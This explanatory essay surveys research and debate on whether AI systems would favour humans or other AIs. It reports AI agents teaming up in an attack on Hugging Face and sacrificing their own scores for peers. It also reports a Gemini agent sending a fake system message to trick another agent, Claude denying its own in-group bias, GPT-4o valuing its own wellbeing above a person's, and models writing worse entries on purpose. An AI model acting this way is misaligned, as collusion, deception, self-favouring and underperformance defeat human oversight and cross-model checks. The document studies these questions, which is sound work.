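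Cooperation among AI systems already matters, because developers often use one model to check another and the check fails if the two team up. Cassel and colleagues say nobody has shown that concern for one another leads current models to do this. However, they discuss a worrying case from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents joined in from "a general inclination to help their peers". Some sacrificed their own scores to test techniques for the others.

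Even so, the agents may not have cared about one another. Cassel and colleagues suggest that they may have regarded the whole swarm as themselves, in which case helping another agent would be no more an act of loyalty than using one hand to bandage the other. If an AI thought of its copies this way, human interests would compete with its self-interest as well as its loyalties.

### Sutskever's case for care for all sentient life

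Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, thinks that an AI's likeness to other minds could make it care about them. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he said that companies should aspire to build an AI that robustly cares about sentient life. He said there was a case that this would be easier than building one that cares about human life alone, because the AI itself will be sentient. He compared this care to people's empathy for animals, which he admitted might not be big enough. He thinks empathy emerges because we model others with the same circuits that we use to model ourselves, since that is the most efficient way.

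An AI could model other beings' feelings on its own feelings only if it were sentient, and nobody knows how to establish whether an AI is sentient. Understanding others this way also wouldn't guarantee kindness, since a torturer needs to know what causes pain too.

Even if the mechanism works, it might not favour humans. People generally feel more for an ape than for a carp, probably in part because an ape is easier to understand by analogy with ourselves. If an AI's empathy worked the same way, it would be strongest for other AI systems, and humans would be in the position animals are in now. Some animals benefit greatly from human empathy, but it hasn't ended factory farming.

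A defender of Sutskever could answer that language models learn to imitate human writers before developers give them a character. A model may therefore represent itself with the same machinery it developed to represent people. If so, humans might be among the beings it understands most easily by analogy with itself.

Patel raised a different objection to getting AI to care about sentient beings, which was that most of them would eventually be AIs, numbering in the trillions or quadrillions. The world's roughly eight billion people would make up about 0.8 percent of the total if there were a trillion AIs, and 0.0008 percent if there were a quadrillion. An AI that cared equally about everyone would have no reason to favour humans, and whenever people's interests conflicted with those of AIs in general, the AIs' interests would almost always outweigh them. Patel was particularly concerned about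 control, since people could be comfortable in such a civilisation and still have almost no say in it.

Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion, but he thought it had merit and that companies would benefit from a short list of ideas to draw on. He also said it would help to cap the power of the most powerful superintelligence, though he wasn't sure how. He added later that a sufficiently powerful system that cared single-mindedly for sentient life might produce results we wouldn't like.

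A cap on an AI's power would limit how far it could act on its preferences, but wouldn't change them. An AI that favoured other AIs and couldn't override people would have to bargain with people, which would give them real protection. However, a cap on the most powerful system would do little about a trillion weaker ones that all cared about the same beings, especially if they cooperated as easily as copies might.

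Sutskever expects things to go well for quite some time if the first several very powerful systems care about humanity or sentient life. He is less comfortable about the long run. One solution would be for every person to have an AI that did their bidding, but he worries that people would end up just reading its reports and telling it to carry on, without taking part themselves. He also offered a solution he said he didn't like, in which people would become part AI through an advanced brain implant and so understand whatever the AI understood. This would partly answer Patel, because humans would no longer be a small separate group. But it would protect only the people who accepted the implant, and would leave anyone who refused it in an even smaller minority.

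### A taste for machine-written text

Researchers have started to measure whom present AI systems favour. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues gave five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, pairs of texts about the same thing, one written by a person and one by a model. The texts described 109 products for sale, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and the models had to recommend one item from each pair. Every pair appeared in both orders because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. The researchers also had 13 research assistants make the same kind of choice, without knowing who had written what, to check whether the AI-written texts were simply better.

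| Writer of the AI text | Item | Models chose the AI text | People chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 78% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% |

The gap is large for products and disappears for GPT-3.5's film summaries. Laurito and colleagues think the likeliest explanation, at least in some cases, is a halo effect, in which a model rates something more highly because another model wrote the description. They worry that people who can't or won't pay for AI help with their writing will lose out. If AI agents later do much of the buying and selling, the bias could gradually push people to the margins of the economy. The comparison with humans is weak because only six human assistants judged each kind of text.

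These results don't show loyalty to other AI systems. Nobody told the models who had written which text, and a person who asks a chatbot to write her advert would get the same advantage. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the choices to see whether models preferred their own writing. Some models write text that every model tends to choose, and some lean towards AI-written text whichever model produced it. After allowing for both tendencies, Żatuchin found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, since 17 of the 120 possible ways to shuffle the labels for which model was choosing gave a gap at least as large.

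A preference of five points would almost certainly have shown up in the data, but one of three points or less could easily have gone undetected. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and tells readers to weigh the analysis with that in mind. Models may still prefer their own text in other settings. In an experiment by Tan and colleagues that Żatuchin also reanalysed, models answering questions leaned about 15 points further towards background text they had written themselves. But a model's own text repeats what the model already believes, so the models may have favoured it because they agreed with it. All five models in the original study also date from 2024 or earlier.

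### How models treat other models

Some newer models do favour their own kind when they know which model they are dealing with. Cassel and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, put five models in seven realistic working situations with another AI agent. They measured how often each model acted as though the other agent's welfare mattered, for example by comforting it or giving up resources for it. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and each saw a label identifying the other agent's model.

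Claude and Gemini showed more concern for agents from their own model family, while Grok showed less concern for other Groks. Averaged across situations, a model's rates for its own family and for others differed by up to 13 percentage points. Within a single situation, a model's rate varied by as much as 75 points depending on the recipient. When the other agent was Claude, Claude usually didn't mention the agent's identity. It acknowledged this bias 10 percent of the time and denied it 3 percent.

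Cassel and colleagues don't know what causes the bias. A model may identify with its own family, or it may have better grounds to trust an agent that reasons as it does. The label itself may also matter, since Żatuchin cites an experiment in which labelling a text as an AI judge's own shifted the judge's scores. A label effect would help explain why models preferred their own kind here but not when choosing between unlabelled texts, though the models here are also much newer.

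A model's role seemed to matter too. In 43 percent of cases, Claude, Gemini and GPT, acting as managers, comforted a subagent that had received hostile comments on its code. Acting as peers, they supported an agent struggling with a mathematical proof in only 14 percent. The agents' troubles also differed, but Cassel and colleagues suggest that managing another agent may bring some responsibility for it. This is mildly encouraging for Hinton, because it suggests that models can respond to being in charge of someone.

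Claude showed the most concern overall. When researchers asked for experiments that put other models in impossible situations, the models sometimes added, unprompted, a way for the subjects to leave. Claude did so 29 percent of the time, GPT 18 percent and Gemini 2 percent. Claude was more concerned when helping required less sacrifice, when the other agent showed more distress, and when the other model was larger. If Claude treats size as a sign of a richer mind, the last result again raises the worry that a model's concern for humans depends on their cognitive capacity, which larger AI systems could exceed.

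Helping another AI can also be bad for the people an agent works for. In one situation, a model had just enough time on shared computers to finish its jobs by a deadline. A second agent then arrived and couldn't start unless the model gave up its place. Grok did so most often. Some newcomers also tried to trick the model into leaving. A Gemini agent, for example, sent Kimi a fake system message saying that the simulation had ended and that it should cancel its jobs. The models generally saw through such tricks.

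Cassel and colleagues call what they measured *apparent* concern, because a model might share a computer to be efficient, or avoid anything that looks like harm without considering who suffers it. Their experiments also had no human recipients, so they can't show whether a model favours AI systems over people. The shared-computer experiment would be a good test of this if the newcomer were sometimes a human colleague.

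### Exchange rates between people and AI systems

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared models' regard for humans and AI systems by making them choose. They gave a model two descriptions of the world, such as one in which a certain number of people from some country survived, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". From many such choices they estimated a utility, a number for how much the model prefers each outcome. For *N* units of some good *X*, such as lives saved in one country, the estimates often fitted a simple curve very well:

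U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, *a* measures how fast the utility rises as *N* grows, and *b* is the utility of a single unit. To find how many units of *X* are worth one unit of another good *Y*, set the two utilities equal and solve for *N*:

N = exp((b of Y − b of X) / a of X)

The exchange rate grows exponentially with the difference in utility, so a small difference can produce a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 0.5 and one unit of *Y* has a utility 1.15 higher than one unit of *X*. One unit of *Y* is then worth about ten units of *X*. If the difference in utility were half as big, one unit of *Y* would be worth only about three.

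Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They write that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright. In a comparison of years of healthy life for particular people and AI systems, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans. In a separate test, which the researchers call preliminary, models moderately preferred futures with more AIs similar to themselves.

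Critics soon questioned the exchange rates. The question asks which "implied state of the world" the model prefers, and the options don't exclude each other. A model might treat lives saved in Nigeria as information about conditions there, not as part of a choice between Nigerians and other people. In one rerun with a reworded question, GPT-4o had much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. When other researchers let the model choose a neutral answer, it consistently valued human lives equally. One of the paper's authors has said the rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before answering.

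These checks compared humans only with other humans, so they don't show whether GPT-4o's preference for its own wellbeing is as fragile. An AI would presumably think before deciding anything important, so one-letter answers are a poor guide to what it would do.

### Relatives, strangers and orders

Models seem less partial to family than people are. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), six models answered 1,296 versions of a question about someone who witnesses a crime. The versions varied how serious the crime was, from minor to critical, and how close the culprit was to the witness, from a stranger to a family member. Each version asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, or whether "you" report it.

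The models nearly always judged it right to report the crime, with a median rate above 90 percent, and the culprit's relationship to the witness made little difference. They predicted that real people would report far less often, especially when the culprit was a friend or relative. Their own decisions were closer to what they judged right than to what they expected of people. So the models could describe family loyalty accurately but mostly didn't act on it. However, the prompts described the culprit as the witness's parent or friend, so even a model answering for itself was deciding about someone else's relative or friend.

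*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) similarly found that many models give relationships less weight than people do, for example when someone breaks a law for a parent instead of a stranger. Some of the more capable models did show loyalty when closeness came with a clear duty of care, such as intervening in a sibling's rehabilitation. Explicit orders had a much stronger effect. In stories where soldiers are ordered to stand down while civilians are in danger, for example, changing other details shifted people's judgments a great deal but models' judgments hardly at all. This is probably because training rewards models for following instructions. If models treat their own instructions the same way, their strongest tie may be to their role, which would protect the people giving the orders better than people like the civilians in these stories.

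In rescue dilemmas, models put humans well ahead of animals, yet they treat people more or less alike, whoever's relatives they are. Humans would be fairly safe with an AI that extended this pattern of concern to digital minds, as long as it ranked those minds with animals rather than with people.

### From choices to conduct

A model's answers to dilemmas and forced choices may not match how it behaves. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model works harder for outcomes that it says it prefers. They used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to rank the preferences of seven newer models, and again found the choices very consistent. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that if an entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving the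 lives of people of a certain nationality. The outcome was one that the model had ranked either high or low. Other AI models judged the entries without knowing which kind of outcome each was written for.

The entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better, because the entries they wrote when urged to make an effort beat their ordinary ones 76.8 percent of the time. We would doubt that a woman cared much about a charity if she worked no harder for it than for one she disliked. The same doubt about the models' preferences makes GPT-4o's odd exchange rates less alarming and models' stated preference for humans over animals less reassuring.

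Writing quality is only one kind of behaviour, though. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences did match the donations they recommended and the requests they refused. A preference might therefore affect an AI's decisions even if it doesn't affect how well the AI works, and decisions matter most if people and AI systems ever compete for help.

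Some of these findings don't fit what developers say they want. Anthropic wants Claude to care about humanity as a whole, and in its constitution asks Claude not to collude with other AIs, including copies of itself, in going rogue. Comforting a fellow Claude doesn't break that rule, but Cassel and colleagues consider a model's bias towards its own family potentially undesirable. In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI says they shouldn't pursue self-preservation as an end in itself. If GPT-4o really values its own wellbeing above a person's, OpenAI probably didn't intend it.

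Zhou and Ackerman also found one case in which a value that developers probably intended changed the quality of models' work. When winning would fund something harmful, of a kind that developers are likely to train models against, the models' entries won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no sponsor, even though no one had told the models to write worse. The models' ranking of whose lives to save had no such effect on their work, so training an AI not to harm people may protect them more reliably than training it to rank them first.

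## Whether a priority for humans would survive reflection, and what it must be to protect them

Tests of current models can't show whether an AI's concern for people would last, because none of them has spent years thinking over its values with the power to change them. A priority for humans might disappear during that kind of reflection, or it might survive in a form that did people no good.

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares (2023) argued that an AI won't automatically value a future full of many kinds of beings. Christiano made his case for tiny amounts of kindness in the comments, where most of the argument was about how much kindness an AI would start with. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, asked what would happen to that kindness when a very capable mind thought it through.

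### Would concern for existing beings come apart?

Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring about the preferences of weak agents who happen to exist. Habryka thinks this idea works for creatures with few options, but not for a mind that can search a vast range of futures for the one that best fits its idea of kindness. For such a mind, small ambiguities would make a large difference, and he thinks "existing", "weak", "agent" and "preferences" are all unclear. He compares this idea of kindness to people's attachment to one continuous stream of consciousness, which will be hard to apply once people can copy themselves and edit their memories.

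Habryka described two ways this could go badly for humans. An AI might stop favouring minds that exist over minds it could create. He thinks it more likely than not that he will come to this view himself, and will give no special consideration to beings that happened to be alive in 2022. Or the AI might still care about something human-like, but use as its reference point an idealised human that few real people resemble. For a language model, that ideal might be a mind far better than any person at producing internet text, though he called this very speculative.

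Christiano summarised Habryka's view as the claim that people who thought for long enough would want to destroy existing beings and replace them with something better, because there was no reason to honour "arbitrary path dependence". Path dependence here means letting what matters depend on how things happened to turn out, such as who happened to be born. The phrase is Christiano's, and Habryka said the summary was inaccurate. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* reprints the exchange with names. Christiano objected that the claim predicts what humans would do after long reflection and isn't about AI at all. He doesn't believe that humans would stamp out 99 percent of their kindness to existing beings, and he expected ordinary people to doubt the prediction too.

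Habryka answered that someone from a pre-modern era might find it strange that later people do nothing for the gods in the sky. Later people stopped because they no longer believed that "god" referred to anything that needed their help, not because they became harsh or decided to abandon their values. Habryka expects an AI to look back on its early concern for existing agents in much the same way.

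The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people stopped making offerings to the gods when they concluded that the gods did not exist, whereas humans would still exist and could object. Another commenter made a related point about fish. People might disagree about whether kindness to fish means giving them pleasure, preserving their natural way of life or leaving them alone, but on any of these views they could probably find something better than killing them. This assumes that only existing fish count. If the AI also counts fish that it could create, then killing the existing fish to make room for a larger and happier shoal might be the best option for both pleasure and natural living. The argument therefore depends on whether beings that already exist have a claim that possible beings lack.

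Ryan Greenblatt took Habryka to be implying that humans would, on reflection, choose their own extinction to free up resources, and found this implausible. Greenblatt might let spare copies of himself end if the resources could do more good elsewhere, but only because he would agree to it. He would probably want to keep alive anyone who didn't want to die. He also expects people to make trades and commitments before they finish reflecting, so their present preferences would still have influence. Habryka doubts that "preferences" has a clear enough meaning to support such predictions, so he thought Greenblatt had missed the point.

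Nobody can run the experiment that would settle this. Habryka's prediction about himself is some evidence, but he also says he wouldn't be surprised to disagree with other people about what kindness amounts to, and that the reflection that led some effective altruists to utilitarianism horrifies him. Carlsmith describes a momentum in discussions of AI risk towards seeing more and more agents, including humans, as unsafe to trust with reshaping the universe according to their reflective values. If that distrust is justified, an AI with ordinary human values could be dangerous too, and similarity to humans is less of a safeguard than Christiano's argument suggests.

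### Would the AI see it coming?

A man who loves his children would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to them, even if he knew he wouldn't mind afterwards. One commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* argued that an AI would treat its own reflection the same way. Agents won't change themselves if they can predict that the change will lead to something horrifying, so an AI that started with any kindness would steer towards a recognisably kind result.

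Habryka replied that he expects the AI's reflection to horrify him, not the AI, because the AI would start with different assumptions about morality and different ideas of how to reflect well. The commenter's argument therefore protects humans only if the AI would already be horrified to lose the actual people, and an AI with some general kindness might not be.

The AI would also have to consider how far its view had shifted in total. Suppose it gives a human 1,000 times the weight of a digital mind, and each round of reflection turns up a fairly good reason to halve that ratio. After ten rounds the two count almost equally. An AI that compared each change only with its latest view might accept all ten, while one that asked each time whether it would have agreed at the outset would probably stop earlier. But the same check would have kept many slaveholders from freeing their slaves, so an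 AI that applied it strictly would give up most moral progress.

A different reply was that a nice person isn't trying to be as nice as possible. Habryka worries that a mind that pushes the idea of kindness to its limit will settle on an odd interpretation of it. But a woman who is kind to her neighbours doesn't search every possible street for the one where she could be kindest, so she never considers replacing her neighbours with people who are easier to please. *Alignment allows nonrobust decision-influences* makes a similar case that a concept can guide a person's choices without being perfect. Two people can have slightly different ideas of what counts as candy and both go on valuing it, though someone whose idea of candy was swapped for the idea of a flower might start eating flowers.

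This is a good answer to the claim that any imprecise kindness must fail. It helps humans less if the AI is relaxed about kindness but single-minded about something else, such as filling space with digital minds. Competition could also select against kindness. According to one answer in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, AI systems will build successors and compete for resources, so those that waste the least on other things will take over. Greenblatt replied that an AI that cared about long-run power could do whatever it needed to keep up and be kind later.

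A very small kindness would barely slow an AI's growth in any case. An AI that gave up a millionth of its resources in each round of growth would be only about 1 percent behind a rival after 10,000 rounds. But Greenblatt accepts that in an all-out race, keeping people alive could take much more than a millionth, for example if the AI had to build huge shelters because industry was boiling the oceans. He is fairly optimistic that AI systems would coordinate before it came to that.

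### Concern that survives in the wrong shape

Yudkowsky and Soares raise a separate objection that applies even if some preference for humans lasts. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI with a few human values is not like an AI that holds all of them weakly. They imagine an AI that shares every human value except a liking for novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever. They don't think this particular outcome is plausible, but it shows how much one missing value can matter.

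They also think that an AI's preferences would distort one another, which is why one that preserved humans might edit them. Yudkowsky and Soares give several other ways in which an AI could care about "free people getting what they want" and produce something terrible:

- It grants any wish within a small budget, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction.
- It keeps people apart so that they can't kill each other, and grants wishes that all but the most careful use to ruin their own lives.
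- It governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It lets people change, but nudges them in whatever direction it likes.
- It moves everyone into a simulation and leaves them alone, and the first person to master the simulation becomes its permanent dictator.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's paradise for nematodes, the distortion is in the word "people". They expect that AI systems won't acquire such a preference in the first place, and that a young AI that did would probably lose it once it started to reflect and modify itself.

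*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* expresses concern for minds of every kind, including ones that run on transistors. It objects that a hastily built superintelligence would probably serve none of them. Soares illustrates this with a parable in which such an AI burns everyone for fuel, then fills galaxies with puppet shows where vaguely human-shaped figures perform strange dances that satisfy drives left over from its training. Humans are still a kind of model for this AI, but none are left alive. The parable is close to Habryka's idealised human, and it is an extreme example of how little being the central case could protect humans.

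*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* includes a commenter's argument that an AI might care about humans and still remake them. A woman who loves her country's culture and could rewrite every detail of it might change it so much that her compatriots no longer recognised it. People who love dogs would like them to be prettier and more obedient. The commenter thinks friends are an exception, because most people wouldn't remake a friend to suit their tastes even if they had godlike power. But the commenter expects an AI to care about humans the way people care about animals or cultures, because human societies spent a long time shaping how friends care for each other, and developers can't correct an AI's values in such detail.

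The exception matters for the comparison with families because parents don't transfer their love to a cleverer child, whereas a priority for "humanity" might allow substitutes. So to resemble family love, an AI's concern for people has to attach to particular people and to what they want for themselves. Paradigm cases offer little reason to expect that kind of concern.

Christiano thinks Soares exaggerates how precise the concern would have to be. If people were helping some creatures who hated the help, most people would try to help in another way. Trying to respect someone's preferences usually involves ideas like autonomy, which don't require working out what a wiser version of that person would want. Soares replied that the harder case is a creature with inconsistent preferences that agrees to every step and ends up somewhere it would never have chosen. He gave the example of teenagers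 with foolish philosophies who gain the power to commit to them permanently.

Someone who worries about spoiling an alien's life can leave the alien alone, as another commenter pointed out. Vladimir Nesov similarly suggested that a rough first version of kindness would be strict non-intervention, plus a fixed amount of computing power to run the protected beings and their surroundings. This would rule out editing people, though it wouldn't stop them from harming each other. The discussion changed Soares's mind a little, and he came to think there was at least one chance in a thousand that a misaligned AI would warp existing humans instead of killing them.

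An AI that picked up a trace of kindness from people might also pick up a trace of cruelty. A commenter who raised this possibility said they might prefer being killed to that outcome. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflicted with what humans wanted, and denied only that it would kill them out of indifference.

### A weight, a share or a rule

Even if the AI's concern stays attached to real people and what they want, the form of the priority matters. As an invented example, suppose that supporting a human takes 1 unit of resources and supporting a digital mind takes 1/10,000. The AI gives a human a weight of 1 and a digital mind a weight of 1/1,000, so each human counts for a thousand times as much.

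If the AI adds up weighted welfare, it will compare what a unit buys:

value per unit = weight of one mind / cost of one mind

Suppose a unit of resources can support either one human, who counts for 1, or 10,000 digital minds, which each count for 1/1,000. The digital minds together count for 10, so every unit would go to them. For humans to come first, their advantage in weight would have to be larger than their disadvantage in the resources they need, and engineers may keep reducing what a digital mind needs. If that fell by another factor of a hundred, one unit would support digital minds that together count for 1,000.

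The AI's reason for not helping people is also a reason to take the resources they already use, such as land, water and sunlight. Moving a unit from a human to digital minds would lower the AI's total by 1 and raise it by 10.

The table compares extra weight for humans, a reserved share of one millionth, and a rule against harming humans, for an AI with a billion units to spend. In the last row, the AI follows the rule but otherwise gives humans no extra weight.

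| Form of priority | If a digital mind costs 1/100 | If a digital mind costs 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold weight | Supports a billion humans | Supports none, and has reason to take from them |
| A share of one millionth | Supports 1,000 humans | Supports 1,000 humans |
| A rule against harm | Supports none, but leaves them what they have | Supports none, but leaves them what they have |

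The weight gives humans everything or nothing. People who met this AI while digital minds were expensive would find it extraordinarily generous.

A thousandfold weight on humans protects them better if the AI counts only minds that already exist. If there are a trillion digital minds and supporting them all takes 100 million units, the AI has 900 million left for humans. If it also counts minds that it could create, it never runs out of better uses for its resources. How much the weight protects humans therefore depends on who is right in the dispute between Habryka and Christiano over existing beings. Even if Christiano is right, humans would still depend on nobody else making digital minds too quickly.

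A share reserved for humans stays the same however many digital minds there are and whatever resources they need, but its value depends on what it is a share of. A millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which would be plenty for everyone alive. A millionth of the Earth's surface is about 510 square kilometres, a little more than Andorra. An AI that gave humans only a millionth of what it had could therefore let them starve while it was confined to the Earth, though the same share would be lavish once it could use the Sun's output. One commenter thinks an AI is least likely to be nice at all while it is still confined to the Earth, because looking after humans would then take the largest proportion of its resources.

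A rule against harm would protect people during that period if it covered the land and sunlight they depend on. But it wouldn't require an AI to provide anything, so an AI could follow it and still let a famine happen. A clever AI might also find a way around the rule. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* includes the objection that an AI which had to act nicely, but had no nice goals, would find a way to bring about a world without humans while never having to be mean. People have wiped out many animal species as a side effect of other activities. A rule that protects individuals also may not protect their kind. A commenter who wishes chickens well, and would spend a large part of their own resources to end factory farming, wouldn't mind a future without chickens. An AI with the same attitude to people might treat everyone alive decently and not mind if no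 more people were born.

A rule against killing any mind that wants to live would protect a few billion humans even among trillions of digital minds, and an AI could accept it without ranking humans above other minds. Sutskever's proposal for an AI that cares about all sentient life would be much safer for people if that care included such a rule than if the AI only maximised total welfare.

### How people put family first

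Parents don't seem to value their own child at a fixed multiple of other children. Suppose a mother has $5 left and needs all of it to keep her son alive, but a one-cent pill would save a stranger's child, so she could save 500 children instead. If she counted her son as 100 children and added up the lives, she would buy the pills. Few mothers would, and most would save their sons even if the pills were cheaper. Some might think afterwards that they had done something wrong.

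For basic needs, family priority works more like a reserved share, and the law sometimes makes it one. In France, a parent with one child can't leave more than half of the estate to other people, however good the cause. Family priority also includes something like a rule against harm, since hardly any parent would have a daughter's kidney removed to save two strangers, though some would give their own. Weights seem to apply to what is left over. The altruists who gave a kidney to a stranger, for example, put the closest person first, but by a smaller margin than other people did. A couple might cancel a daughter's riding lessons to help after an earthquake, and the worse the earthquake, the more willing they would be.

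People sometimes set aside a fixed share for strangers too. Many effective altruists pledge a tenth of their income to charity, and that share doesn't depend on how many people need help. So if an AI regards humans as strangers and other AI systems as its family, people could still live well on a fixed share of its enormous resources.

But the strangers' share may shrink when people's own families are insecure, as Welzel's argument about threats to survival suggests. One commenter asked how many of your own children would have to face starvation before you would kill a dog for meat, and for most parents the answer is probably one. Another replied that billionaires buy land in Maine for nature reserves, and that struggling people are the ones who can't afford to spare animals. Humans in the strangers' position would do much better with a rich AI that had no serious rivals than with one fighting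 to survive.

### Does coherence favour a weight?

People get by with this mixture because they rarely examine it. An AI that wanted coherent values might try to reduce the mixture to one formula, and the simplest is to add up weights.

One argument for doing so concerns incomplete preferences. An agent has these if it has no preference between some options, even when one of them is made slightly better. An AI might treat human welfare and digital welfare this way, and refuse any trade that makes either side worse off. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, once argued that such preferences weren't inherently flawed. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he says that Soares convinced him otherwise. An agent with incomplete preferences could commit to a more complete set and do better even by its original standards.

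For example, suppose a coin toss decides which of two trades someone will offer the AI. If it lands heads, the AI can give up 1 unit of support for humans and get 100 for digital minds. If it lands tails, the AI can do the reverse. Neither side gains anything if the AI would refuse both trades. If it commits beforehand to accepting whichever one comes up, humans and digital minds each gain 49.5 units in expectation.

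Having an exchange rate isn't the same as having a fixed weight, though. An AI could rank outcomes by this formula:

value = s × ln(H) + (1 − s) × ln(D)

Here H is the amount of support that goes to humans, D is the amount that goes to digital minds, and s is a number between 0 and 1. The formula gives a complete and consistent ranking. An AI that maximises it spends exactly the fraction s of its budget on humans, whatever each kind of mind costs. For example, doubling the cost of supporting humans halves H, which subtracts the same amount, s × ln(2), from the value of every way of dividing the budget, so the best division doesn't change. The less support humans get, the more support for digital minds the AI will give up to provide humans with one more unit. Since ln(0) is minus infinity, it never leaves humans with nothing.

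So a fixed share of resources can be as coherent as a weight. Present models may already lean towards fixed shares, since Mazeika and colleagues found that the value a model placed on increasing amounts of something often followed a logarithmic curve. If an AI's values followed such curves and added up across different goods, it would divide its resources among those goods in fixed proportions. But the estimates came from forced one-letter choices, and Mazeika and colleagues did not show that the model's values would add up across goods.

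Accepting one principle could still lead an AI to replace the share with a weight. If every individual's welfare matters equally, however many others there are, going from one billion happy humans to two billion should be worth far more than going from one happy human to two, but the logarithm gives both the same value because each is a doubling. An AI that applied this principle to humans and digital minds alike would have to give up the formula, and the debunking argument against partiality might lead it to accept the principle. To keep the share, it would need to care that humanity has a place in the future as well as caring about each person. People sometimes care in this way, spending much more to save the last hundred tigers than to save a hundred cats.

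Favouring beings who already exist raises a similar question. Suppose the AI refuses to replace today's people with slightly happier ones. It would also have refused to replace the happier people if they had existed first, so its preference depends on history. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, a speaker called J sees no compelling reason for agents to avoid such preferences. The other speaker, N, answers that they lead agents to pass up certain gains. J replies that most real systems meet only a weaker condition, which is that nobody can lead them through a series of trades that they accept one by one but that leaves them worse off (a money pump).

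An AI that refuses to replace existing people with happier ones isn't open to a money pump, because it declines to trade. Whether it passes up a gain depends on what it values. A mother who won't exchange her son for a more cheerful boy loses something only if she wanted cheerful sons in general. Coherence doesn't determine whether the AI should care about these particular people or about happy people in general. If it cares about these people, reflection aimed only at consistency gives it no reason to stop.

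The rule against harm faces a harder problem, because almost everything an AI does carries some risk to someone. If the rule forbids every risk, the AI can't build a bridge or recommend a medicine. If it allows small risks for large enough benefits, the AI is trading human lives against other benefits, and the rule works like a weight. Parents accept such tradeoffs. They drive their children to piano lessons, though every trip has a tiny chance of killing the child, but they would never accept a child's certain death in return for a million lessons. A parent makes a few thousand such trips and can usually ignore the total risk. An AI that made a million decisions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, would expect to cause about one death a day, and it would know this when deciding what its rule allowed.
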